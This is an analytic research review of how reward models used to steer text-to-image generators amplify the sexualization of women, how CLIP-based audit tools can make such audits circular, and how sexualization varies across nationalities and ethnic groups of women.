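The change was measured with an NSFW classifier from Freepik and with the skin exposure ratio. The classifier sorts images into neutral, low, medium and high. Every class except neutral counted as NSFW, so many of these images may be only mildly suggestive. The skin exposure ratio counted face skin as part of the person but not as exposed skin.

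### What the optimization did

PickScore caused the largest overall increases in NSFW rate and skin exposure. On average, the NSFW rate rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects, and skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects. Using PickScore with PixArt-α raised the NSFW rate by 25 points, the most of any pairing of reward and generator. In sample images, women lose clothes and take up sexualized poses over successive rounds, although neither was in the prompts.

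On SD-Turbo, ImageReward and the LAION score also raised the NSFW rate more for female subjects. Abdel Magid and colleagues give no percentages for plain CLIP or the control, but both had a smaller overall effect than PickScore. Because PickScore started as a CLIP model, the comparison with CLIP suggests that training on users' choices added to whatever bias CLIP already had.

However, the comparison isn't entirely fair. Reward models use different scales, and the experiment gave each one a different weight, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS. PickScore might have ranked first partly because its weighted reward changed the images more overall. Comparing the rewards after each had changed the images by the same amount would test this.

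The control is also hard to interpret because the paper's main text describes it as adding fine detail, while the appendix says it removes detail. Removing detail could favour smooth bare skin over patterned fabric even without any learned preference.

Although the prompts named six racial or ethnic groups, the sexualization results are not broken down by race. A separate experiment tested whether steering changes the apparent race of the person in an image. It started with images of people from several groups and used prompts that named no race, such as "photo of a doctor". Among images that did not initially show a White person, 89% did after steering with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. The race labels also came from CLIP, which is a problem because CLIP was one of the reward models being tested. HPS had the strongest effect on race and PickScore had the strongest effect on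 sexualization, so a reward model that does well on one kind of bias can do badly on the other.

### Whether the bias is in the reward or the generator

Each optimized image has the same prompt and generator as its starting image, so the average change must come from steering with PickScore. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a correlation between two models' biases would. It supports the claim that steering these generators with PickScore sexualizes women more than men, but it doesn't show that PickScore itself treats women and men differently.

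A formula for fine-tuning shows why. Developers usually fine-tune a generator to raise the reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the ideal result:

$$\pi^*(x \mid p) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid p)\, e^{R(x,p)/\beta}$$

The original model generates image *x* with probability π_ref, and the fine-tuned model with probability π\*. A smaller *β* means a weaker penalty. If the reward model scores sexualized images higher than others by a fixed amount *δ*, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a sexualized image by *e*^(*δ*/*β*).

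If that factor is 5 for both women and men, but the original generator sexualizes 5% of women and 1% of men, the rates rise to 20.8% and 4.8%. The increase is about 16 points for women and 4 for men, although the reward favours sexualized images of both equally. Noise optimization works differently, but it too can find only images that the generator is able to make. Some of the difference between 19 and 7 points could therefore come from the generators.

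A direct test would use a reward model such as PickScore to score photographs of the same people clothed and in swimwear, with the same neutral prompt. The pictures of 21 women and 20 men from the brain-response study would suit this test. If swimwear raised the score more for women than for men, the bias would be in the reward model. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched images that varied the person's gender and race, but not clothing. They found, for example, that reward models tend to score women higher for jobs that mostly women do.

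### Classifier errors before and after

Comparing each image with its own starting point removes one of the problems with NSFW classifiers. With sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the observed change is

$$\Delta o = (s - f)\,\Delta\pi$$

where Δπ is the true change. A classifier that wrongly flags many ordinary pictures of women does so both before and after the optimization, so most of those errors cancel out. They don't cancel if optimization also gives the images a glossier style that the classifier associates with pornography.

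Unequal sensitivity is a bigger concern. If the true increase were the same for both genders, *s* − *f* would have to be about 2.7 times as large for women to produce the reported result. This is possible. In the human check by Wolfe and colleagues, a different classifier caught sexualized images of women at roughly twice the rate it caught those of men, though the check included very few images of men. The skin exposure results make this explanation less likely, because they don't depend on the NSFW classifier and show a similar difference.

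The wording of the prompts also limits the result. The prompts all ask for a full-body photo, their settings include beaches and beds, and "female" may have different associations from "woman" in captions. The averages apply to this set of prompts, not to what users typically request.

### Preference data as a possible source

Pick-a-Pic is a plausible source of PickScore's bias. Its prompts came from people using a public app, and *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) acknowledges that the second version of the dataset contains NSFW prompts. Researchers have also found illegal material in Pick-a-Pic. HPS's developers edited their prompts, and ImageReward's annotators rated harmlessness, which may explain why PickScore had the largest effect. But the three models differ in other ways, and ImageReward still raised the NSFW rate more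 for female subjects on SD-Turbo.

Retraining PickScore without the sexual prompts and repeating the noise optimization would test this explanation. The dataset has user identifiers, according to *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), so researchers could check whether a few very active users account for much of the preference for revealing images.

Comparisons between women and men in the preference data are less informative. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined choices between an image of a man and an image of a woman doing the same thing. Pick-a-Pic users preferred women for 11 of 18 activities, while annotators in the HPS data preferred men for 18 of 26. If each activity's preference were a coin flip, splits at least this uneven would occur about 48% and 8% of the time, respectively. A preference for images of women also doesn't show a preference for sexualized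 images.

### From noise to fine-tuning

Noise optimization affects only the image in progress, whereas fine-tuning changes the generator for every user. Liu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with PickScore to study why such training makes a generator's images less varied. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* describes a generator trained partly on Pick-a-Pic and acknowledges that the generator could produce NSFW images. Nobody seems to have published NSFW rates for women and men before and after fine-tuning with PickScore.

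The closest evidence concerns video. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned one video generator separately with three reward models. They then prompted it with sentences such as "An East Asian person is baking", and had three vision-language models judge the gender of the person shown. The percentages in this table are converted from the paper's bias scores:

| Reward used for fine-tuning | Men's average score minus women's, in standard deviations | Women in the videos |
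|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| HPS 2.0 | +0.60 | 4% |
| HPS 2.1 | −0.10 | 39% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 31% |

The direction of each reward's bias matched the change in the videos, but the size of the bias did not predict the size of the change. PickScore's small preference for women tripled their share. The study measured who appears in the videos, not whether they are sexualized, but if fine-tuning amplified a preference for bare skin in the same way, a bias that looks negligible in the scores could be obvious in the output.

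A reward model's effect can also change when developers combine it with others. T2V-Turbo, a video model that used HPS 2.1 with two other reward models, showed fewer women than the model it was built on. When Cai and colleagues used HPS 2.1 alone, it led to more women being shown. PickScore's effect on a commercial generator may likewise depend on what else the developers used.

Reward-based training can also reduce sexual content if the reward penalizes it. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) used an NSFW classifier as the reward. Before training, the prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced people wearing swimsuits, and afterwards it produced swimsuits laid flat. As a side effect, the training removed the people instead of changing how the generator depicted them. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trained a generator with a safety reward on prompts about nudity, and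 reports that sexual content fell faster than other harmful content.

Cai and colleagues' last experiment could be adapted to test the whole chain from preference data to sexualized images. They built two artificial preference datasets of 2.94 million image pairs each. Each pair had one image of a man and one of a woman, with the same activity and ethnicity. One dataset always marked the man as preferred, and the other always marked the woman. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to fine-tune the video generator. Women appeared in 2% of the videos when the reward model had learned to prefer men and 35% when it had learned to prefer women, so changing the preferences changed the output. Researchers could do the same with pairs of adults who differ only in how much they are wearing, fine-tune an image generator with each reward model, and measure the gender gap.

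## Auditing CLIP-based generators with CLIP-based tools

Many image generators contain CLIP, and so do many of the tools that researchers use to audit them. When both do, the audit is partly circular. If CLIP links women with sex, that link may lead the generator to sexualize women and the tool to flag harmless pictures of women. The tool may also share the generator's blind spots and fail to flag pictures that most people would call sexualized. In either case, the score partly reflects CLIP rather than the pictures, and an auditor can't detect this from the score alone.

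### Where the overlap comes from

The overlap is most direct when an auditor scores images with the same encoder that the generator used. VQGAN-CLIP changes each image until its CLIP embedding is close to the prompt's. An auditor who used the same CLIP model to check whether the image fits the prompt would learn almost nothing, because the method has already optimized the image for that score. Stable Diffusion overlaps less with a CLIP-based scorer because it uses only CLIP's text encoder, and a separate network generates the image.

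A judge can also overlap with a generator through the training data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.1* model card, the developers filtered LAION-5B with LAION's NSFW detector, which works on CLIP embeddings, and dropped images rated more than 0.1 likely to be unsafe. According to a copy of the card on AlphaNeural, they later trained version 2.1 for another 155,000 steps with the limit at 0.98, which removes only images the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe. An auditor who scored this generator's output with LAION's detector would be looking for the kind of image that the same detector had helped remove from the training data.

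A generator that doesn't use CLIP may still have been trained on data that CLIP filtered. Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering was more likely to keep captions containing "queen" or "girl" if they also had a word for women, and captions containing "technology" or "career" if they also had a word for men. A generator trained on the remaining image-caption pairs can learn some of CLIP's associations.

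Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP after generation, in its safety checker. The checker embeds the finished image with CLIP, compares it with a fixed list of sexual concepts, and returns a black square if the image is too close to one of them. Any later audit can therefore assess only the images that passed this filter. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan lost 17 of 150 images to the checker for three prompts about women. NSFW Detector's "sexy" score for these prompts averaged 0.71. Assuming every hidden image would have scored 1, the corrected average is 0.74 if the original average excluded the black squares, or 0.82 if it counted them as zeros.

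Wolfe and colleagues instead reported the images that Stable Diffusion blocked along with those that NSFW Detector flagged. Counting blocked images as sexualized avoids the undercount, but it makes part of the result depend on CLIP.

The reward model that steers a generator and the model that evaluates its images can both be based on CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14 to label the race and gender of generated people. For each of eight groups, they averaged its embeddings of portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender. Each generated image then got the label of the closest average. CLIP was also one of the rewards used to steer the images, and another CLIP model, ViT-H/14, helped find the starting noise. Steering could therefore move an image's embedding towards the "White" average without changing how the person looks to a human viewer.

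This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole shift, because plain CLIP, the reward closest to the judge, moved images of non-White people to the "White" label less than half as often as ImageReward, which is built on BLIP. A few hundred human labels would show how much of either change people can see.

### How the overlap changes the gender gap

A shared association can make the gap look too large. If a generator sexualized nobody and made pictures similar to the web photographs that Leu and colleagues tested, an audit with LAION's detector would still show a gap of about 18 percentage points at the error rates they found.

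Filtering the training data with the judge can have the opposite effect. Suppose a detector catches 80% of sexualized pictures, and a developer uses it to clean a dataset that contains 1,000 of them. The 200 that remain are the ones the detector misses, and the generator learns from those. It then sexualizes 10% of women and 2% of men, mostly in the style of the remaining pictures. The original detector might catch only a tenth of such images, while an unrelated detector might still catch 80%. Ignoring false positives, the audits would find:

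| Judge | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Detector that filtered the training data | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 points |
| Unrelated detector | 8% | 1.6% | 6.4 points |

The same detector can therefore exaggerate the gap for one generator and hide it for another, depending on how each generator's developers filtered the training data. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the direction of the error is hard to predict because later training steps included many of the pictures that had been filtered out earlier.

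### Three judges that make the same mistakes

Auditors can run several detectors and average the scores, but this helps much less when the detectors share a lineage. The correction has the same form as the one for images from the same prompt. If the errors of *n* judges all have the same variance, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

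independent ones. For three judges with an assumed correlation of 0.8, that is 3 / 2.6 ≈ 1.15. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

Counting only the images that two detectors both flag doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each wrongly flags 15% of ordinary pictures of women. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same harmless picture 2.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure is

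$$0.15^2 + 0.8 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 \approx 12.5\%$$

so the rule removes only about a sixth of the false positives. Agreement between CLIP-based detectors is weak evidence that they are right.

An auditor can measure this correlation only on images with human labels, because two detectors' raw scores can also be similar when both are accurate. The formula covers only errors that vary from image to image. If all the detectors give women higher scores by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that bias.

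### The argument for using the generator's own embeddings

Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that CLIP is biased, but argue that it is suitable for evaluating Stable Diffusion 2.1 because the model uses the same embeddings. To compare two prompts, they generated 50 images for each and averaged the cosine similarity across all 2,500 pairings of an image from one prompt with an image from the other. Images of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to images of men, 0.59 to images of women and 0.41 to images of people of nonbinary gender.

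That premise is doubtful. The paper says Stable Diffusion uses CLIP ViT-L/14, which is true of the early versions, but Stability AI lists a different encoder, OpenCLIP-ViT/H, for version 2.1. So does Hugging Face's page for *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, a version packaged for Apple devices. The paper doesn't name the CLIP model that calculated the similarities. If it was ViT-L/14, the audit and the generator used different encoders, which undermines the defence but also makes the audit less circular than its authors assumed. Even if both used the same CLIP model, the comparison would use its image encoder, while Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder.

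Sharing embeddings with the generator wouldn't make CLIP better at evaluating its images. If CLIP's image encoder tended to place people of any gender close to men, images of "a person" would look male in this test whatever the generator drew. CLIP is better suited to the narrower question of how another CLIP-based system would interpret the images. Hong and colleagues use it that way, and treat its demographic labels as a record of CLIP's associations, not as facts about the people pictured.

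Ghosh and Caliskan's better argument is that people agreed with CLIP. They had annotators rate pairs of images on a five-level scale from very similar to very dissimilar, and report that each level corresponded to a range of cosine similarities, with an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.84. This is useful support, but they don't explain who the annotators were or whether they set the ranges beforehand. If they chose the ranges to fit the annotations, some of the agreement is automatic. "Very similar" starts at 0.63, so the small difference between 0.64 for men and 0.59 for women happens to cross the boundary between two levels.

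None of this affects the sexualization finding, which came from NSFW Detector. The average "sexy" score was 0.26 for images of "a woman" and 0.04 for images of men. Because NSFW Detector does not use CLIP, it could catch what LAION's detector had left in the training data, although its own errors may differ by gender.

### The lineage of the judges

NSFW Detector uses MobileNet V2, a small image network with no text encoder, so it is independent of CLIP. But it probably shares training data with the VQGAN that Wolfe and colleagues tested. MobileNet models usually start from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and that VQGAN was also trained on ImageNet.

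The Freepik detector in the reward-model study has a less clear link to CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues, citing the 2023 paper on EVA-02, describe it as a vision transformer based on EVA, as does PyPI's *NSFW Image Detector* page. EVA-02's developers hid parts of each training picture and trained the network to reproduce the features that a large CLIP model computed for those parts. If Freepik started from EVA-02's weights, its detector descends indirectly from CLIP, which is also the direct basis of PickScore, the reward model with the largest effect on sexualization.

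The overlap between generator and audit tool matters more when a reward model steers the image than in an ordinary audit. Optimization can exploit patterns that raise a model's score but are invisible to people, and a related model may respond to the same patterns. But Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured bare skin with Google's MediaPipe software, which separates skin, clothing and hair, and their sample images visibly lose clothing. The overlap could have affected the exact NSFW percentages, but it is unlikely to have created the gender difference.

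| Audit | Judge | Overlap through CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, VQGAN-CLIP | NSFW Detector, checked by two people | None known |
| Wolfe and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | NSFW Detector and the safety checker | The checker uses CLIP |
| Ghosh and Caliskan, sexualization | NSFW Detector | The checker hid some images first |
| Ghosh and Caliskan, default gender | CLIP similarity and human comparisons | Same family, perhaps a different model |
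| Abdel Magid and colleagues, NSFW rate | Freepik's detector | Probably indirect, through EVA |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues, skin exposure | MediaPipe | None known |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues, race and gender | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP is also a reward |
| Dinkar and colleagues, sexualization | Sixty women | None in the ratings |

A tool that is independent of CLIP can still be inaccurate. MediaPipe may share nothing with CLIP and still measure only skin, and NSFW Detector missed many images that people considered sexualized.

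### Making an audit less circular

One remedy is to add a classifier that isn't based on CLIP. The *NSFW Classifier*, for example, is based on a Google vision transformer and is 92% accurate, according to its Hugging Face page. Hong and colleagues used labels from both Amazon's Rekognition software and CLIP to check whether CLIP's filter removed women's pictures more often than men's. By Rekognition's labels, the share of pictures kept was 3.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. By CLIP's labels, the filter kept 25% of women's pictures and 28% of men's. The agreement is reassuring, but both sets of labels leave out any faces that Rekognition failed to detect.

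The auditor also has to check where a detector's training labels came from. Freepik trained its detector on 100,000 images with synthetic labels, which presumably means another model labelled them. A new network trained on a CLIP-based tool's labels would inherit that tool's mistakes. The generator's training data needs the same check. Freepik publishes both this detector and F-Lite, an image generator trained on pictures marked safe for work. Before using the detector to audit F-Lite, an auditor would need to know whether it was used to select those pictures.

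Human raters can catch errors that all the software shares, provided they see a random sample. Showing them only the images on which the detectors disagree would save money but miss these errors, because detectors that make the same error agree with each other. If 1% of the images that every detector passed are sexualized, raters need to see about 300 of the passed images for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor should draw this sample separately for women and men, with the safety checker off. Using human raters removes the overlap in software, but they may still share some of the assumptions about women's bodies that shaped the web data.

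The auditor can also add images with known labels to the generated ones. The SOBEM photographs show the same women fully clothed and in a bra, and the photographs from the brain-response study show women and men both clothed and in swimwear or underwear. If a judge flags the clothed women in these photographs more often than the clothed men, the generator can't be the cause, because it didn't make the pictures. But the labels record what people are wearing, not whether the picture sexualizes them. Real photographs also lack the distortions and style of generated images, so a judge that does well on them can still fail on the generator's output.

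A more demanding test would use two generators and two judges, with CLIP in only one of each, and have people rate a sample of images from both generators. If the CLIP-based judge's scores differ from the human ratings mainly on the CLIP-based generator's images, and the other judge's scores don't, the shared encoder is the likely cause. FLUX.2 could serve as the generator without CLIP, since it uses a language-model encoder. Its developers would have to disclose whether they used CLIP to select its training images, because that selection might reintroduce the overlap the test is meant to exclude.

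## Sexualization of Asian women and other women of color

An accurate comparison of women with men can still hide large differences among women. A generator may sexualize women of one ethnic group far more often than anyone else, yet the overall gender gap will look small if few of the images show those women. The rates in this example are invented:

| | Women | Men | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
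| Group A | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Group B | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

If group A appears in only 5% of the images, the rate for all women is 7.2% and the overall gap between women and men is 2.2 points. Comparing the groups without separating women from men is also misleading, because it hides the fact that the men's rates are the same in both groups. With equal numbers of women and men, the rates would be 17.5% for group A and 5.5% for group B.

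### The difference of differences

To find out whether the gender gap depends on ethnicity, an auditor has to subtract one gap from the other:

$$(W_A - M_A) - (W_B - M_B) = (30 - 5) - (6 - 5) = 24 \text{ points}$$

Statisticians call this an interaction. It is zero if both groups have the same gender gap, even if the generator sexualizes everyone in group A more. Abdel Magid and colleagues estimated interactions in the scores that reward models give to matched sets of AI-generated images, using a regression:

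$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \text{error}$$

With two races and two genders, each coded as 0 or 1, the interaction coefficient β₃ is the gender gap in scores for one race minus the gender gap for the other. On average, 23 of the 30 prompts with the largest interactions named an occupation, so the gender gap differed most between the races when the prompt was about work.

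Interactions are hard to measure precisely because they combine the sampling error of four rates. With 100 images in each cell of the example, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about 12 to 36 points. The standard error is twice that of the gender gap averaged over both groups, so equal precision takes four times as many images. An interaction can also disappear when the auditor compares ratios instead of differences. If the rates for women and men are 20% and 10% in one group and 10% and 5% in the other, the gaps differ by 5 points, but women's rate is twice men's in both groups.

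*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) reports that region and gender interact in how many cultural symbols appear with a person. Eastern women had an average of 3.90 symbols and Eastern men 2.52, compared with 2.43 for Western women and 2.37 for Western men. The gap between women and men was 1.32 symbols larger for the East than for the West (*p* = 0.003). Women account for nearly all of the difference between East and West, which a comparison by region alone would miss. Cultural symbols are not sexualization, but an audit of sexualization could use the same design.

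### Scores by nationality in Stable Diffusion 2.1

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, the latest open version in 2023 but now several generations old. They used 136 prompts that began "a front-facing photo of" and then specified a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender. Each prompt named one of 27 countries, one of six continents, or no place, and the model generated 50 images for each prompt.

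They had not planned to study sexualization, but noticed how many pictures of women from certain countries the safety checker had blacked out. They then scored the images with NSFW Detector, which divides its confidence among five categories, including "sexy" and "neutral". They published these averages for women:

| Country in prompt | "Sexy" | "Neutral" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
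| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Men had an average "sexy" score of about 0.04. The paper doesn't give men's scores by country, so a true difference of differences can't be calculated. Using 0.04 for both Venezuelan and British men leaves only the difference between Venezuelan and British women, 0.77 − 0.16 = 0.61. Separate figures for men would probably not change this much, because no prompt about men produced an NSFW result.

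A difference of 0.61 is too large to be due to chance. Even if the scores for each prompt varied as widely as their averages allow, the 95% interval would be about 0.46 to 0.76. By the same cautious standard, the difference between India and the USA could be from −0.12 to 0.26. These intervals treat the images as independent and apply only to this prompt wording.

The scores are less reliable than the sampling suggests. An image's five category scores should add up to 1, so the averages for any two categories can't add up to more than 1. They do in nine of the 11 rows, and rounding could explain this only for the USA. Ghosh and Caliskan don't explain the discrepancy. They also describe each average as based on 2,500 values, although 50 images should produce only 50 values per category. Their similarity test did use 2,500 values per comparison, so they may have mixed up the two methods. The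 text also gives the UK's score as 0.11, while the table gives 0.16.

If the "neutral" column is right, the "sexy" score can be at most 0.71 for Venezuela, 0.49 for Colombia and Peru, and 0.42 for Mexico. India's can be at most 0.23, which is lower than the USA's score. The finding about Latin American women therefore looks much more reliable than the one about Indian women. The finding about Egyptian women is also doubtful, because the paper lists them among those the model sexualized but their score is below that of American women.

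The 17 images that the safety checker hid from the detector came from the prompts for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru. The true averages for these countries are therefore probably higher than correctly calculated averages of the remaining images.

Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the images and found that women from the USA and Europe mostly appeared in headshots, while images of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women showed and accentuated their breasts and hips. Their observation supports the general finding without relying on the detector and suggests that part of the difference came from framing. Repeating the test with "full-body photo" in the prompt would show whether the women's clothing and poses also differed.

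### A similar pattern on the web

*'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), by Germany's international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, had already found large differences between nationalities in more than 20,000 images and websites from searches such as "Brazilian women". Google's image analysis tool rated over 40% of the pictures as probably racy for countries such as Brazil and the Dominican Republic, compared with 5% for German women and 4% for American women. The reporters checked every flagged picture by hand, which would reveal false positives but not racy pictures the tool missed.

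They also examined the pages that the pictures came from. Of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women", 61 led to sexist or objectifying content, compared with 16 for German women and 6 for French women. Many of the pages belonged to dating sites or to agencies that offer foreign brides to Western men. A nudity detector would miss cases where an ordinary portrait appears on a page that presents the woman as available for purchase.

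The article gives no figures for searches such as "Brazilian men", so it shows differences among women but not how the gender gap varies. In its best comparison, the tool flagged 41 of 100 pictures for "Brazilian women" in English but only 9 of 100 for the same phrase in Portuguese. If the tool rated Brazilian women as racy only because of their skin tone, it should have flagged both sets at similar rates. The difference suggests that English-language pages use different pictures of Brazilian women or describe them differently.

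This matters for Stable Diffusion because much of its training data came from English captions. Birhane and colleagues found an explicit term in 28% of the "Latina" image-text pairs in LAION-400M. A model trained on such pairs is likely to associate Latin American women with sexual images. Training data is therefore the most plausible main cause of the nationality differences, but the evidence is indirect. DW studied search results rather than LAION, and Google's ranking also affected which pictures appeared.

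Ghosh and Caliskan also suggest that human annotators of LAION images could have added bias. That seems a less likely source for the captions, because LAION took them from web pages. People's ratings did influence the aesthetic score that helped select training images. If the raters preferred revealing pictures of some groups of women, the score could have strengthened the pattern, though nobody seems to have tested this.

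In a University of Washington news release (2023), Caliskan says that there is less data on underrepresented groups and that much of it is stereotypical. Ghosh argues that "better" data alone would not solve the problem, because social practices also produce these results. His point is fair and compatible with the data explanation, since those practices affect which pictures people publish and how they caption them.

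The method that Girrbach and colleagues used for gender stereotypes could test the role of training data. For each of the 27 countries, researchers would find captions that mention women and that country, measure the share of matching pictures that are sexualized, and compare it with the share in the generator's images. With 27 countries, a correlation above about 0.38 would be statistically significant. Comparing the captions of similarly dressed women would show whether the wording sexualizes them beyond what the pictures do.

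### Why Japan scored so low

Japan's score of 0.13 is hard to reconcile with other reports about Asian women. Heikkilä and a colleague with Chinese heritage received many sexualized Lensa avatars, while their white colleague received few. DW found that searches for "Thai women" were more likely to return racy pictures than searches for "American women".

Part of the conflict comes from treating Asian women as one group. The scores for India and Japan average 0.26, the same score Ghosh and Caliskan report for "a woman" with no nationality. An auditor who pooled the two would conclude that Stable Diffusion treated Asian women like women in general. The six Asian countries in the study also didn't include Thailand, so Japan's low score doesn't contradict DW's result.

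Prompt wording could explain more of it. Ghosh and Caliskan wrote "from Asia" instead of "Asian" to avoid confusing ethnicity with where someone lives. That suited their question about nationality, but it avoided a word with strong sexual associations in the training data. "Asian" was one of the harmless words that returned pornography in the LAION search portal. "Japan" probably appears more often in captions about travel, food or news. Lensa learned from photographs of the user's face, so its images could reflect her apparent ethnicity without a country name in the prompt.

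Doh and colleagues did use the word "Asian" with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Among prompts that named no other trait, Asian women were the only group whose images were significantly more similar to the model's "attractive" images than to its "unattractive" ones, as measured with CLIP. This fits the idea that wording matters, but the difference was only 0.009 on a correlation scale and concerns attractiveness, not sexualization.

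Filtering and style are also possible causes. Stability AI filtered the training data more strictly for version 2.1 than for the first versions, which may have removed many sexual pictures of East Asian women. Ghosh and Caliskan also asked for photos, whereas many of Heikkilä's avatars resembled anime characters. NSFW Detector scores "hentai" separately, so a sexualized anime picture might not raise the "sexy" score.

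These explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality wording | Replace "woman from Japan" with "Asian woman" or "Japanese woman" | Scores rise for women but not for men |
| Filtered training data | Compare version 2.1 before and after its later training on less filtered data | Scores rise after that training |
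| Photographic style | Ask for an anime portrait and count all sexual categories | Scores rise more for Japanese women than for others |
| Close framing | Ask for a full-body photo | Japan moves closer to the Latin American countries |
| Differences within Asia | Add Thailand and other Asian countries | Japan stays low while some others score high |

Comparing version 2.1 with an early version would be a poorer test of filtering, because the two also use different text encoders. Wording would be the easiest factor to test first, since it needs only new prompts.

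### Newer studies of Asian, Black and Latina women

East Asian users have reported sexualization in more recent generators. Lan, An and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Far East*, asked 36 people from China, Japan and South Korea to create pictures of an attractive East Asian woman with DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. The participants made 675 images from their own prompts and explained which features seemed biased. They were satisfied with about half of the images from DALL-E and Midjourney but only 14% of those from Stable Diffusion.

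Their complaints about sexualization and feminization came up 64 times, compared with 144 for Westernization, such as heavy make-up or a sharp face. Only 15 of the 64 concerned revealing clothing. Others concerned flawless skin (12) or youthful looks (10), which needn't be sexual. Because the prompts included the word "attractive", these results can't be used to estimate how often a neutral prompt leads to sexualization. But no participant used words like "sexy" to describe their own ideal of an attractive East Asian woman, so the revealing clothes seem to reflect the models' idea of attractiveness more than the users'. Lan and colleagues studied only East Asian women, so they can't show whether these women fared worse than men or other women.

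*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) approached the question from the opposite side. It examined sexual images from Stable Diffusion models whose prompts didn't mention race, and found that most of the people shown looked White or Asian. This could mean that the models associate Asian people with sexual content, but it isn't the same as finding that they sexualize Asian people often. The two are related by

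$$P(\text{sexual} \mid \text{Asian}) = \frac{P(\text{Asian} \mid \text{sexual})\,P(\text{sexual})}{P(\text{Asian})}$$

If Asian people appear in 30% of sexual images and 30% of all images, there is no special association between Asian people and sexual content. A control set of nonsexual images, generated from prompts that don't mention race, would provide the baseline rate.

Abdel Magid and colleagues already have much of the material for a good test on Black and Latina women, with 36 full-body prompts for each combination of race and gender. Splitting their results by race would show whether PickScore's effect was stronger for some women than others. The unoptimized images would also show any racial differences that the generators produce without a reward model.

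Doh and colleagues point out that broad racial labels can also leave out groups. When prompted with "Asian", Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 both drew only people who looked Northeast Asian. Results for "Asian women" in these models therefore don't cover South or Southeast Asian women, who have to be tested with separate prompts.

### How women saw their own group depicted

In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed 14 people about images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated for their gender and nationality. They showed each participant 50 images for each of two prompts. Participants ranked 20 images by how well the images matched their expectations, then explained their choices.

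The women from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela all objected to sexualized pictures. The Venezuelan woman was so angry that she didn't speak for the first few minutes of the task. She said that some of the women in the pictures were naked or had flirtatious expressions, and that women in Venezuela don't walk around like that. The Mexican woman pointed out topless figures and skimpy outfits that the safety checker had let through. The Egyptian woman found the sexualized images "pretty upsetting", even though the average score for Egypt was only 0.28 in the earlier study.

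The safety checker contributed to their anger. It had blacked out eight of the 50 images for "woman from Venezuela" and one for "woman from Mexico". The participants asked about the black squares before they began ranking, and the interviewers explained that the model had blocked those pictures as too sexual. This explanation may have made them more alert to sexual details in the other images. Their reaction also shows that blocking images doesn't necessarily prevent offence, because users can infer what the model generated.

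Ghosh and colleagues also collected rankings from 133 online workers, but only for images of "a person", so their evidence on sexualization comes from interviews with one woman from each of three countries. The interviews are enough to show that the images can hurt people and to confirm the detector's results for Mexico and Venezuela by eye, but too few to estimate how many women would feel the same way. In the published quotations, women from China, Pakistan and Bangladesh complained of other stereotypes, such as face masks and rural poverty. This is consistent with lower sexualization for some Asian nationalities, but again only one woman represented each country.

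### Skin tone, dress and the classifier

The difference of differences, which compares the gender gaps of two groups, removes some classifier errors. It cancels an error that adds the same amount to every woman's score, and an error that affects women and men from one country equally. It does not remove an error specific to women from one group. For example, a detector might treat the midriff left bare by a sari as sexual, which would raise the score for Indian women only.

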